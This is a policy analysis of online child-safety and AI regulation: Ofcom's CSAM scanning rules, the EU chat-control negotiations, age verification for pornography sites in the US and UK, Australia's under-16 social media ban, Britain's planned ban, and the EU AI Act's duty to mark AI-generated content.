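On 16 November Ofcom also announced stricter rules under its codes of practice, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). According to Martin, large platforms will have to detect abuse images in public posts, including images nobody has seen before. Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" in tools for detecting such images, but it dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

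The Act forbids Ofcom from using its codes of practice to recommend automated analysis of private messages. For encrypted chats, Ofcom's revised guidance lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that British police have reported. Platforms do not have to follow the new rules where doing so would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need for design changes will not excuse them on their own.

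Campaigners had asked Ofcom to require client-side scanning, but Ofcom replied that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices. This probably prevents it from ordering Apple or Google to build a scanner into a phone's operating system. The same limit may not protect a messaging app, which runs on a phone but is part of a service that Ofcom regulates. Ofcom left the possibility of requiring scanning in apps to section 121.

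The Act has therefore not yet forced any company to scan encrypted messages or develop a way to do so. The power may still influence companies that want to avoid a notice, but nobody has measured this effect.

### The EU's proposed regulation

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have allowed a court or independent authority to issue a "detection order" requiring a service to search for known abuse images, new ones or grooming. Encrypted services were not exempt. Companies could choose their own technology, but it had to be effective, reliable and no more intrusive than the state of the art required. A new EU centre would have offered free detection software, but the proposal did not resolve the conflict between scanning and encryption.

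The proposal relied on client-side scanning to check encrypted messages, but the European Parliament and eventually the member states rejected this method, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. In 2023 Parliament decided that detection orders should be a last resort, limited in time and approved by a judicial authority. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a position that dropped the explicit duty to scan, according to a campaign site quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

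Since then, the main dispute has been about voluntary scanning by companies. EU privacy law generally forbids messaging services from scanning private messages, but since 2021 a temporary exemption has let them scan for child abuse material. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and the EU renewed it in July. According to anoni.net, it now runs until 3 April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use the exemption.

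The member states and the Commission want to make this voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, while some others would limit it to known images, according to anoni.net's summary of a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. Parliament wants mandatory searches aimed at particular users, approved by a judge and limited to known images. Its approach would produce far fewer false alerts, as the table's third row suggests, but it would miss offenders nobody yet suspects. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the sixth round of political talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats.

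By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, which France described in the November cable as a concession by the member states. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would not require any company to scan encrypted messages, but a company that chose to would have a better legal argument for doing so.

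Both sides have increased the pressure. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the regulation. The IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU agreed "without delay", according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

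The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators aim to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considers that far from certain. If they fail, the temporary exemption will continue. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), companies that use the exemption will have to publish their scanners' number of hits, false positives and error rates from 1 February 2027. The Commission is due to publish its evaluation a year later, two months before the exemption expires.

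## Age checks for pornography sites

A website that wants to keep out children has to ask every adult visitor for proof of age. In the 1990s American judges concluded that no available technology could keep children out without also shutting out adults.

### How three Supreme Court cases treated the technology

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material online to someone known to be under 18, or to display patently offensive material where children could see it. A website had a defence if it required a credit card or an adult access code, or if it took "reasonable, effective, and appropriate actions" to keep children out by any feasible method. In Reno v. ACLU (1997) the Supreme Court called the second defence "illusory", because effort alone did not qualify and no effective method existed. Chat rooms and email lists could not establish anyone's age.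 Websites could ask for a credit card, but that cost too much for sites that sold nothing, and it excluded adults without cards. The Court struck down the rules because they would have kept adults from material they had a right to see. Justice O'Connor thought the internet might one day have separate adult zones, but wrote that the Court had to judge the law by the technology of 1997.

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and material harmful to minors. In Ashcroft v. ACLU (2004), the Court kept the law on hold by five votes to four. The majority thought that filtering software on home computers would burden adults less and might work better, since filters can also block foreign sites and a child with a payment card could pass the law's age check. The evidence was five years old, so the Court sent the case back for newer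 evidence. In 2007 the trial judge found that no product on the market could reliably verify a web user's age, and blocked the law permanently.

Texas passed a similar law in 2023. Any commercial site on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors must check visitors' ages, using identity documents or records such as mortgage and employment data. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement by six votes to three. The majority noted that most teenagers now carry smartphones. It also noted that gambling and pornography sites already verified ages online, so adults could still get in by proving their age.

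Better technology only partly explains the different result. In 2004 the government had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. The Paxton majority applied an easier test because it regarded the burden on adults as incidental, so Texas did not have to prove how many children the checks would stop. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have kept the stricter test, though she accepted that Texas might pass it.

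### Britain's first attempt

Part 3 of Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to ensure that under-18s could not normally reach their material, and allowed a regulator to have internet providers block sites that refused. Ministers chose the British Board of Film Classification as the regulator. They planned to bring the rules into force in April 2018, then moved the date to July 2019. Weeks before the second date, they admitted that officials had not notified the European Commission of the guidance, which EU rules required them to do, and postponed again. In October 2019 the government announced that it would not bring the rules into force, and would pursue the same aim through a broader law on online harms.

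Companies already sold age checks based on documents, credit cards and phone records, so the technology was not the main obstacle. Several sued the government after it dropped the plan. Privacy campaigners had objected that the Act set no specific privacy rules for companies that would learn who watched pornography. The Act also left out social media, where many children come across pornography. But ministers had caused the delays themselves, and anyone investing in age checks now had reason to doubt the next British deadline.

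The Online Safety Act 2023 revived the age-check requirement and made Ofcom responsible for enforcing it. Sites that publish their own pornography had to comply from January 2025, and sites that host users' uploads had to comply from 25 July 2025.

### What "highly effective" means

Under the new Act, a site's age check must be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, and children must not "normally" be able to encounter pornography there. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) sets four criteria:

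- Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests.
- Robustness is how well it works in real conditions, including poor lighting and children's attempts to fool it.
- Reliability means that it gives consistent results and relies on trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness means that it avoids or minimises bias between groups of people.

Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet these criteria if a site uses them properly. It rejects tick-boxes, typed birth dates, debit cards, warnings and terms of service that ban children. It has also ruled out age inference, in which a platform guesses a user's age from their behaviour, because this works only after the user has spent some time on the platform.

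In *Age checks to protect children online* (2025), Ofcom said it had decided against setting numerical thresholds, such as 99 percent accuracy, "at this stage", pending better testing methods and industry standards. The vendors' trade association had called Ofcom's wording too vague and asked for numbers, as Biometric Update's *‘Highly effective age assurance’ poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA* reported. Yoti, which sells age checks, also wanted a more precise definition, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom’s guidance on age checks for porn sites*. The complaint is fair, although vendors have a commercial interest in a threshold that excludes weaker competitors. Ofcom says a site breaks the rules if its check "routinely fails" or lets through a "material number" of children, without defining either phrase.

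The result is a performance standard with no set way to measure performance. Ofcom can easily act against a site that has no check, or one that a child can pass with a photograph of an adult. It would find it harder to prove that a site with a certified product and orderly written records lets in too many children. Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* reported in July 2026 that Ofcom seemed to be moving towards measurable performance data.

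### How the methods work

| Method | How it establishes age | What the user reveals to the checker | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-ID matching | Compares an identity document with a picture of the user | Name, birth date, document details and face | Forged or borrowed documents |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from a face | Face, but no name | Errors among people close to 18 |
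| Open banking | The user's bank confirms that the user is over 18 | Which bank the user has | Some adults will not connect a bank account |
| Credit card check | The issuing bank confirms that the card is valid | Card details | A child may use a parent's card |
| Mobile network check | The network confirms that someone has removed its adult content filter | Phone number | The phone may be in a parent's name |
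| Email-based estimation | Software looks at where else someone has used the address | Email address and traces of its past use | Adults with new addresses may fail |
| Digital identity wallet | The user shares a stored proof of age | Possibly only that the user is an adult | The wallet company must check the user first |

In all seven methods, the pornography site needs to know only whether the user passed, but the company that runs the check may learn much more.

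In photo-ID matching, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the two faces. Without the selfie, a child could pass by uploading a parent's licence. Many systems also use liveness detection to check that a real person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the user to move.

Open banking reveals less. The user picks their bank, logs in and agrees to let it tell the age-check company only whether they are over 18. The bank checks the birth date it already holds, and the company sees neither that date nor the account. Credit cards work as proof of age because British banks may issue them only to adults, but the user has to type in card details, and knowing a card number does not prove that the card belongs to the user. A site can reduce the risk of someone using another person's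 card by having the bank send a code to the cardholder.

Facial age estimation uses software to estimate a person's age from their face, without looking the person up. Developers train the software on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it learns which patterns go with which ages. Its margin of error is too wide to separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so Ofcom expects sites to set a "challenge age" above 18. Anyone who appears younger than that must pass a second check, as in shops that ask for identification from customers who look under 25.

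If tests show that the software may overestimate a 17-year-old's age by seven years, it could estimate 24. A challenge age of 25 would then send the child to a second check, which may require a document, while a challenge age of 21 would let the child in. But a challenge age of 25 also sends most adults in their early twenties to the second check. Services that told Ofcom they had a challenge age set it between 20 and 25, most often at 21.

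### What Ofcom counted

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) mainly covers the first six months of the full rules. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand data from 32 services: 19 for pornography, nine for social media and four for dating. It combined their answers with surveys, web traffic estimates and a study that tracked children's devices. Ofcom acknowledges that the 32 services are not representative and that its research cannot establish cause and effect.

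The 32 services completed over 69 million age checks from July to December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The true total is higher, since some data for July and December were missing. Facial age estimation accounted for 68 percent of checks on the pornography services.

This figure shows that companies installed the technology and people used it. It does not measure how many children were kept out, and one person may complete several checks. On average, 57.8 percent of users who completed a check were judged to be over 18 or over the challenge age. The rest included adults who looked young, and Ofcom does not know how many of them passed a later check.

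Ofcom also reports that the share of children who encountered a highly effective age-check method rose from 25 percent in July 2025 to 43 percent in January 2026. These figures cover only children aged 8 to 17 who had their own social media profile and remembered being asked to prove their age, and they do not measure how many failed the check.

### Did the checks keep children out?

An Ofcom tracking study comes closest to showing whether age checks reduce children's visits to pornography sites. Ofcom's researchers installed software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and followed each child for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight percent visited a pornography service, the same share as in the previous round, published in May 2025.

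But probably fewer of these visits led to pornography. A "visit" could be as short as one second and counted even if the child saw only a request for proof of age. Half of the children who visited a pornography service went only to services with checks, and 87 percent of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Five children had visited such services in both rounds of the study. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to eight.

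Five children are too few to support a general estimate, and some children moved to other services. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first round and 25 services in the second. About 4 percent of the children in the study reached services with freely accessible pornography and most likely saw some. The study also excludes older teenagers, who are more likely to want to get round restrictions and are better at doing so.

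Dating apps show that a site can run many age checks with little effect. The share of 15- to 17-year-olds online who used at least one of the three most popular apps was 12 percent in May 2025 and still 12 percent in December, after checks had begun. The samples were small, but two of the four dating services Ofcom examined had no liveness detection at the time, and several had no challenge age.

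### Where the visitors went

All of Britain's ten most popular pornography services now have age checks. Sixty-four of the top 100 had them in June 2026, up from 41 the previous August, and another ten blocked British users. The remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone. Among less popular services, a quarter or fewer had checks.

Services that introduced checks lost visitors sharply. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third overall. Some of this decline probably reflects people watching less, as 47 percent of adults said they were in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. Other visitors moved to services without checks. Ofcom followed 17 services that never introduced checks and found that ten gained traffic, including one that grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. The number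 of services in the top 100 with checks began to fall in 2026 as those without them became more popular. American studies cited by Ofcom found a similar shift after state laws took effect.

Some visitors disappeared from the British figures because they used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. A site that checks only British visitors then lets these users in without an age check. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from about 1.2 million before 25 July 2025 to 2.2 million. These figures do not show users' ages or motives, and many people use VPNs for privacy or work.

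A quarter of children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom in March 2026 that they had used a VPN in the past six months. Only 5 percent said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may not admit this to a researcher, and the children most interested in pornography may behave differently from the average. In a separate survey of people who had watched pornography online, 77 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN at some point, though not necessarily for that purpose. The law firm RPC argues in *Online Safety* that Ofcom must do more to help sites deal with VPNs. But a child does not need a VPN while a search engine leads to sites without age checks. In May 2026, such sites made up 33 percent of first-page Google results for general pornography searches.

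Sites have a reason to comply late, because a site that installs checks loses visitors to rivals that don't. The D.C. Circuit similarly feared that Ford would lose sales if it met the 1975 exhaust limits before General Motors did.

### Weak checks and unpaid fines

Cost is a smaller obstacle than lost traffic, at least for large services. Most of those Ofcom examined paid 10 pence or less per check. Even so, some had left out basic protections:

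- More than a third of the services that used facial age estimation had no challenge age, though most pornography services did.
- Two services had no liveness detection when they answered Ofcom. Elsewhere, users reportedly fooled facial checks with a video game character.
- Many relied on a single check, which does not stop a child from later using an adult's account.
- Only six supplied figures on successful appeals, so nobody can say how often the services wrongly shut out adults.

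Some sites show a blank page until the user passes the age check, while others first show blurred or supposedly harmless pictures. Children stayed longer on sites that showed clear images before the check. Ofcom considers a blank page the safest design.

By July 2026, Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 percent of those services had either introduced age checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. In September it fined another provider £700,000 for having no checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and said the site had since introduced checks (Ofcom, 2026). On 30 November it fined four more companies a total of £875,000 (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*).

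Large sites that check ages can also face scrutiny. CNA's *UK media regulator investigates Pornhub over age checks* (2026) reported that Ofcom opened an investigation into Pornhub in September. Pornhub had already closed its site to new British registrations in February.

Fines have little effect on foreign companies that ignore them. In October Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), told a House of Lords committee that collecting money from overseas sites without British assets can be particularly difficult. Ofcom can ask a court to have a site blocked or cut off from income, but only while the site is breaking its duties. A provider that blocks British users can therefore leave its fine unpaid without facing such an order, and could later reopen. Griffiths asked for the power to seek orders over unpaid fines alone. American carmakers had no comparable way to avoid enforcement,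 because they could not sell a car without the EPA's certificate.

### Did the law improve the technology?

Facial age estimation has improved, but much of the improvement came before the British rules. NIST, the US measurement agency, tested such software on visa photographs in 2014 and 2024, and the best product's average error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1. Face analysis software of every kind improved over that decade as developers adopted better neural networks and larger collections of photographs. The 2017 Act may have encouraged some vendors to invest, but it never created the promised market.

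All seven methods on Ofcom's list existed when it published the guidance in January 2025. Later test results would not isolate the effect of British law, since the same vendors sell to customers in American states, Australia and France. Average error is also a poor measure of how well a product distinguishes 17-year-olds from adults, because it could fall just from better estimates for 50-year-olds.

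The law had a much clearer effect on the use of age checks, which rose 23-fold once the rules applied. Without the law, pornography sites had little reason to introduce checks that drove away visitors. Pressure from Ofcom also improved how some companies used existing products. The dating services it examined began adding challenge ages and liveness detection after it contacted them. Reusable proofs of age, which could spare people repeated checks, have developed more slowly. Digital identity services accounted for only 2 percent of completed checks on the pornography services.

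### The privacy objection

A leaked list of people who proved their age to watch pornography could expose them to blackmail or reveal their sexuality to their families. In 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach involving an outside customer service company might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the company had used to review appeals about age. Discord is not a pornography site, but these users had also submitted documents to prove their age.

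Many adults do not trust the checks. One participant in Ofcom's research said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". In a survey of people who said they would give up online pornography because of worries about proving their age, 94 percent cited concerns about personal data. Such worries weaken child protection if they lead adults to support sites that ignore the law.

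Ofcom and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reply that a site must obey both sets of rules in full. A site can choose a method that collects little data, and the checker can delete that data and pass on only a yes or no. One pornography service told Ofcom that its supplier kept faces and identity documents for no more than an hour, and two social media services said they analysed faces on the user's own device. These are the companies' own descriptions, and users have no practical way to confirm that a picture has been deleted.

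The regulators are right that an age check need not create a permanent file on every visitor, but some of Ofcom's other advice may require more data. Ofcom wants sites to offer appeals and to consider repeating checks, and an adult whose face looks too young often has to prove their age with a document, the kind of material exposed in the Discord breach.

To reduce the risk, France's regulator requires pornography sites to offer at least one age check in which the site does not learn who the user is and the company doing the check does not learn which site the user wants to visit. A breach at either company would then reveal less, as long as the two do not combine their records.

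## Minimum ages for social media accounts

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025, and platforms must take "reasonable steps" to enforce it. Doing so is harder than checking ages on a pornography site, which only has to separate children from adults. Social media platforms must tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and many people that age have neither a driving licence nor a credit card.

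The regulator, eSafety, first focused on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law covers only accounts, so a child may still watch YouTube videos without logging in.

### What counts as a reasonable step

The law sets no maximum number of underage accounts. eSafety's compliance update of March 2026 explains that the regulator looks at everything a platform has done, and that a platform can't rely only on the age people type in when they sign up. It recommends several layers of checks, which might work like this:

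1. The platform compares the birth date a new user types with the age range that Apple's app store holds for the device.
2. Software looks for signs that an existing user is younger than they claimed.
3. The platform asks a user it suspects to take a facial age estimate or a similar quick check.
4. If doubts remain, or a parent reports the account, the platform asks for stronger proof, such as a check through a bank or an identity document.

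eSafety also expects platforms to make it easy to report a child's account, to stop users who gave an age under 16 from simply raising it, and to avoid locking out people who are old enough.

Feasibility matters because a court deciding what was reasonable would consider the platform's service, the available technology and the other rules the platform must follow. The government's explanatory memorandum to the 2024 bill added each method's cost, effectiveness and effect on privacy to those factors. Cost may be a weak excuse for the largest platforms, because most British services pay little per check.

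The Act also restricts how platforms may check ages. They cannot make a government identity document the only way to prove age, which protects people without documents but means that platforms must offer another method. They also must not use the data they collect for other purposes.

### The technology trial

The Australian government commissioned a trial of age assurance technology, but Parliament passed the law in November 2024, before the results were in. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company, examined more than 60 products from about 50 suppliers. It reviewed the suppliers' descriptions of their products and ran tests, some with school students. In its final report, in September 2025, the company concluded that platforms could check ages effectively while protecting privacy, though no single method suited every service. Its business is certifying such products, so it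 had some interest in a market for them.

In June 2025 Australia's public broadcaster reported that, in early tests, face-scanning software estimated students' ages to within 18 months only 85 percent of the time. According to eSafety, the trial found facial estimation effective for confirming that someone is well above or well below an age limit, but its error rates are known to be higher for children near 16.

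### Why 16 is a hard place to draw the line

Suppose a program's estimates follow a bell curve centered on a person's true age, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About two-thirds of its estimates then fall within 1.5 years of the true age. The table shows how often people of different ages would pass if the platform accepted estimates of at least 16, or of at least 18.

| True age | Passes a threshold of 16 | Passes a threshold of 18 |
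|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 16% | 1% |
| 15.5 | 37% | 5% |
| 16.5 | 63% | 16% |
| 17 exactly | 75% | 25% |
| 17.5 | 84% | 37% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 91% |

With a threshold of 16, more than a third of children aged 15 and a half pass the check, and the same share of people aged 16 and a half fail it, even though they are entitled to an account. Raising the threshold to 18 stops nearly all the 15-and-a-half-year-olds. But it also sends about 63 percent of 17-year-olds to a second check, including three-quarters of those who have just turned 17. Many of them will find the second check harder than an adult would, because they have fewer documents.

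More accurate software would help. If errors follow the same curve, the broadcaster's figure implies a standard deviation of about one year. A threshold of roughly 17.2 would then hold the pass rate at age 15 and a half to 5 percent, and only about 40 percent of 17-year-olds would need a second check. No threshold would eliminate errors, because people look the same just before and just after they turn 16.

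Allowing repeated attempts removes much of the protection. If attempts were independent, a child with a 37 percent chance of passing each one would have a 90 percent chance of passing at least once in five. The real figure is probably lower, since software tends to make similar mistakes about the same face, but a child can also change the lighting or put on make-up. Suppliers generally recommend no more than five attempts, and eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more.

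### Five million accounts

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they identified as belonging to under-16s. By early March 2026, they had blocked over 310,000 more, including some that children had tried to open after the law took effect. The platforms supplied these numbers under legally enforceable notices. eSafety warns that the figures do not show whether any platform has complied with the law.

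Surveys found a much smaller change. In January and February 2026, eSafety asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 about their children's accounts. The share of children with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 49.7 percent before the law took effect to 31.3 percent afterwards. About seven in ten of those who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had their accounts, as did 64 percent of those on Facebook and 49 percent of those on YouTube.

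A larger study, which the regulator is running with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, found an even smaller fall. It follows more than 4,000 children, along with a parent or carer of each, for over two years. The first results, published in July 2026 as eSafety's *Early days, early insights*, compare answers from just before the law took effect with answers three months later:

| Children aged 10 to 15 who | Before | Three months later |
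|---|---|---|
| held an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 86% | 81% |
| used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |

The two surveys may disagree partly because one relied on parents. In the larger study, a third of parents whose children used social media did not know about it at three months, up from a quarter before the law. Some children may have stopped telling their parents, and some parents may have assumed the law had ended their children's use. The parents' survey also included 8- and 9-year-olds and asked parents to recall which accounts their children had before the law.

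### How the two sets of figures fit together

Platforms report how many accounts they remove, while the surveys measure how many children still have one. A 13-year-old might have two Instagram accounts, a Facebook account, an abandoned TikTok account and a Snapchat account. If the platforms remove all but the Snapchat account, they report four removals, but a survey still counts the child as having an account.

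Australia has roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. If half had accounts, as the parents reported, the first 4.7 million removals amount to nearly four for every child with an account. Some children had several accounts, and platforms had to remove unused ones too so that children couldn't go back to them. The count also includes restrictions on services a child may never have opened, because some companies let one account work across several platforms.

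Fewer children hold accounts after the removals, but the effect on use was slight. In the first two months of 2026, eSafety saw no notable change from a year earlier in complaints about cyberbullying or image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts. The larger study found more use of messaging apps and more frequent gaming, but little change in sport or time with friends. It cannot separate the law's effect from other changes over the same months, because the law applies nationwide and there is no comparable group of Australian children outside it.

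Later figures are no more encouraging. Teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point, according to data published in August (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). A study in the British Medical Journal in June found that 85 percent of a group of 12- to 17-year-olds still used restricted platforms (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). That age range includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who may lawfully have accounts.

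### Most children never faced a check

Inaccurate software only partly explains why children still have accounts. In the larger study, about half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had not yet checked their age. In the parents' survey, two-thirds of those whose children still had accounts gave the same reason. Other children had accounts that listed them as 16 or older, or had passed a check that overestimated their age. eSafety found few used a VPN, another person's identity document or a parent's help.

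Several platforms had made it easy for children under 16 to stay. At least one invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check, and said this was to protect people who had mistyped their ages. eSafety thought it obvious that many children would take the check in the hope of passing. Most platforms did not check ages when someone opened an account, or soon afterwards. Some let a child who had entered a real birth date come back the next day with a false one. One asked a mother for a lawyer's letter before it would act on her report about her own child.

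Other platforms did better. Some logged out all their Australian users and made them pass an age check to log back in, and some invested in software to spot children from their behaviour. These differences help the regulator, because a company will struggle to argue that a precaution was infeasible if a competitor has already adopted it. The EPA used a similar argument when it relied on Ford's progress to judge what General Motors could do.

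### What the regulator has to prove

By March 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the evidence must establish that a platform "has not implemented appropriate systems and processes". Showing that children still hold accounts is not enough to win in court. The companies hold most of the evidence eSafety needs. It had sent 23 legally enforceable demands for information by then and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of the cases by the middle of the year.

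In June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. The bill would also let the regulator, eSafety, compel companies to hand over board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). eSafety could demand documents from app stores and suppliers of age checks too, which would let it check the platforms' claims against other companies' records (AdNews, 2026, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

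By October the commissioner had the new powers, including the power to question current and former employees, and the maximum penalty was A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Australian laws usually set fines in units whose value rises with inflation, which probably explains the difference from A$99 million. On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that eSafety was using the powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services. eSafety had not yet filed the case, more than ten months after the law took effect.

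The law also faces two constitutional challenges, from Reddit and from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, which the High Court heard in November. The Digital Freedom Project argues that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. ABC News reports that Reddit also raised political expression, along with privacy, and objected to being grouped with the other platforms. As reported, neither challenge depends on compliance being impossible, unlike the gunmakers' first lawsuit in California.

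### How platforms and supporters read the duty

The platforms say they are complying. In August Meta said it had removed access to more than 750,000 Australian Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s. It uses AI to look for clues to age in posts and profiles, such as birthday parties and school grades. But Meta complained that platforms were removing teenagers inconsistently, and called for a "single reliable age signal" from the phone's operating system or app store, as Stanciuc reports.

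Having app stores check ages has some merit. A family would have to prove a child's age only once, and a teenager who lost access to one app could not simply move to another with weaker checks. It would also shift much of the work and legal risk from Meta to Apple and Google. eSafety noted in March that some platforms had not adopted the age signals already available, even though they had argued for years that app stores should do more.

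Supporters of the law think the companies lack the will to comply. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, said in March that "these platforms have the capability to comply today". The evidence supports her on children who never faced an age check, because platforms had tools they chose not to use on them. The evidence is weaker for 15-year-olds who take a check and pass. A platform could reduce those errors with a higher threshold and a stronger second check, but it would then turn away or inconvenience many people who are old enough. The law requires "reasonable steps", which leaves the platform to choose that balance and a court to judge the choice later.

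Like other soft clauses, the wording also gives platforms little reason to develop better checks, which would cost them young users.

### Britain assessed feasibility first

The British government announced its own ban for under-16s on 15 June 2026. The technology department, DSIT, asked Ofcom to report by October on what "highly effective" age checks would look like at 16, so that Parliament would have the findings before considering the regulations. Ministers had already committed to the policy, but Ofcom's findings could still influence the rules.

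Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), sent first impressions the next day. He thought that checks at 16 should be technically feasible, but that fewer methods would be available than at 18, because credit cards and email-based estimation would not work. He expected accuracy problems near the age limit and asked the government to make its regulations as clear and specific as possible. He also doubted the behaviour-based software that some platforms had relied on in Australia, because the evidence did not yet show that it could enforce a ban effectively while protecting privacy.

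Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. It found four methods capable of being highly effective: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, banking checks and facial age estimation. Adults could also use three other methods that Ofcom already accepted for age checks at 18. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* that some people with existing accounts may not need a check if the platform already holds reliable evidence of their age.

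VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), a summary of the assessment, shows how heavily the methods depend on documents:

- Facial estimates can be wrong by a few years near 16, so Ofcom suggests a higher challenge age, with a document check for anyone who appears too young.
- About 90 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds in Britain have a bank account, which gives many of them another option.
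- Around 150,000 people of that age have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* reported that 16- and 17-year-olds without photo ID would probably have to take some action to get access. Enforcing the ban accurately would therefore burden some teenagers it does not cover.

Ofcom left out age signals from phones and app stores, although eSafety counts their use as good practice. Baker (2026), of the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, objected that someone who has already proved their age to Apple or Google would reveal less by reusing that result than by handing over more data. This argument holds only if the first company checked the person's age, but according to VPNLab, another Ofcom report published that day concluded that app stores generally accept whatever age a user enters.

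### The draft regulations

The government laid its regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026. If both Houses approve them, the ban will begin on 26 May 2027, and Ofcom is due to list the large services it covers by 7 May, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026). The government expects the list to include the best-known platforms, as well as Discord and Pinterest. *Childhood first* (2026), from Britain's culture department, DCMS, says the rules will apply to services that show users one another's content and have either an endless feed or certain other features designed to hold attention. Messaging apps, educational services and services mainly for listening to music will remain open to children. A platform could therefore avoid the ban by changing its design, which might help children more than a better age check would.

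The government presents "highly effective" checks as a tougher requirement than Australia's "reasonable steps". That requirement should make the easiest cases simpler to prove. A platform that lets people in on a typed birth date, as many did in Australia, would have no highly effective check, so Ofcom would not need to weigh everything else the platform had done. Cases about the quality of a check will be harder. If a platform uses facial age estimation with a low challenge age and lets in many 15-year-olds, Ofcom and the platform may argue about how many mistakes are too many, because Ofcom has set no numerical limit on errors for its existing checks at 18.

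Ofcom does not expect the ban to keep every underage child off social media. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said that "we should expect that motivated children will seek to bypass the restrictions", and compared them to alcohol laws, which have not ended underage drinking. Ofcom plans to report within a year of the ban's start on how children get round it.

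## Marking AI-generated content

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise synthetic pictures, audio, video and text. This duty, set out in Article 50(2), has applied since August 2026. When the Act was adopted, engineers could hide a mark in a picture and have it survive ordinary copying, but a determined person could still remove it. Marks in short passages of text barely worked.

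### What Article 50(2) requires

A provider (a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name) must mark the system's outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. The sentence that imposes this duty doesn't mention feasibility, but the next one requires the provider's technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Read literally, a provider must mark outputs even if doing so is hard, but the mark only has to be as good as current technology allows.

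Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July define the four qualities:

- An effective solution lets people tell the system's output from other content.
- A reliable one identifies that output accurately in normal conditions.
- A robust one stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- An interoperable one works across different companies' systems.

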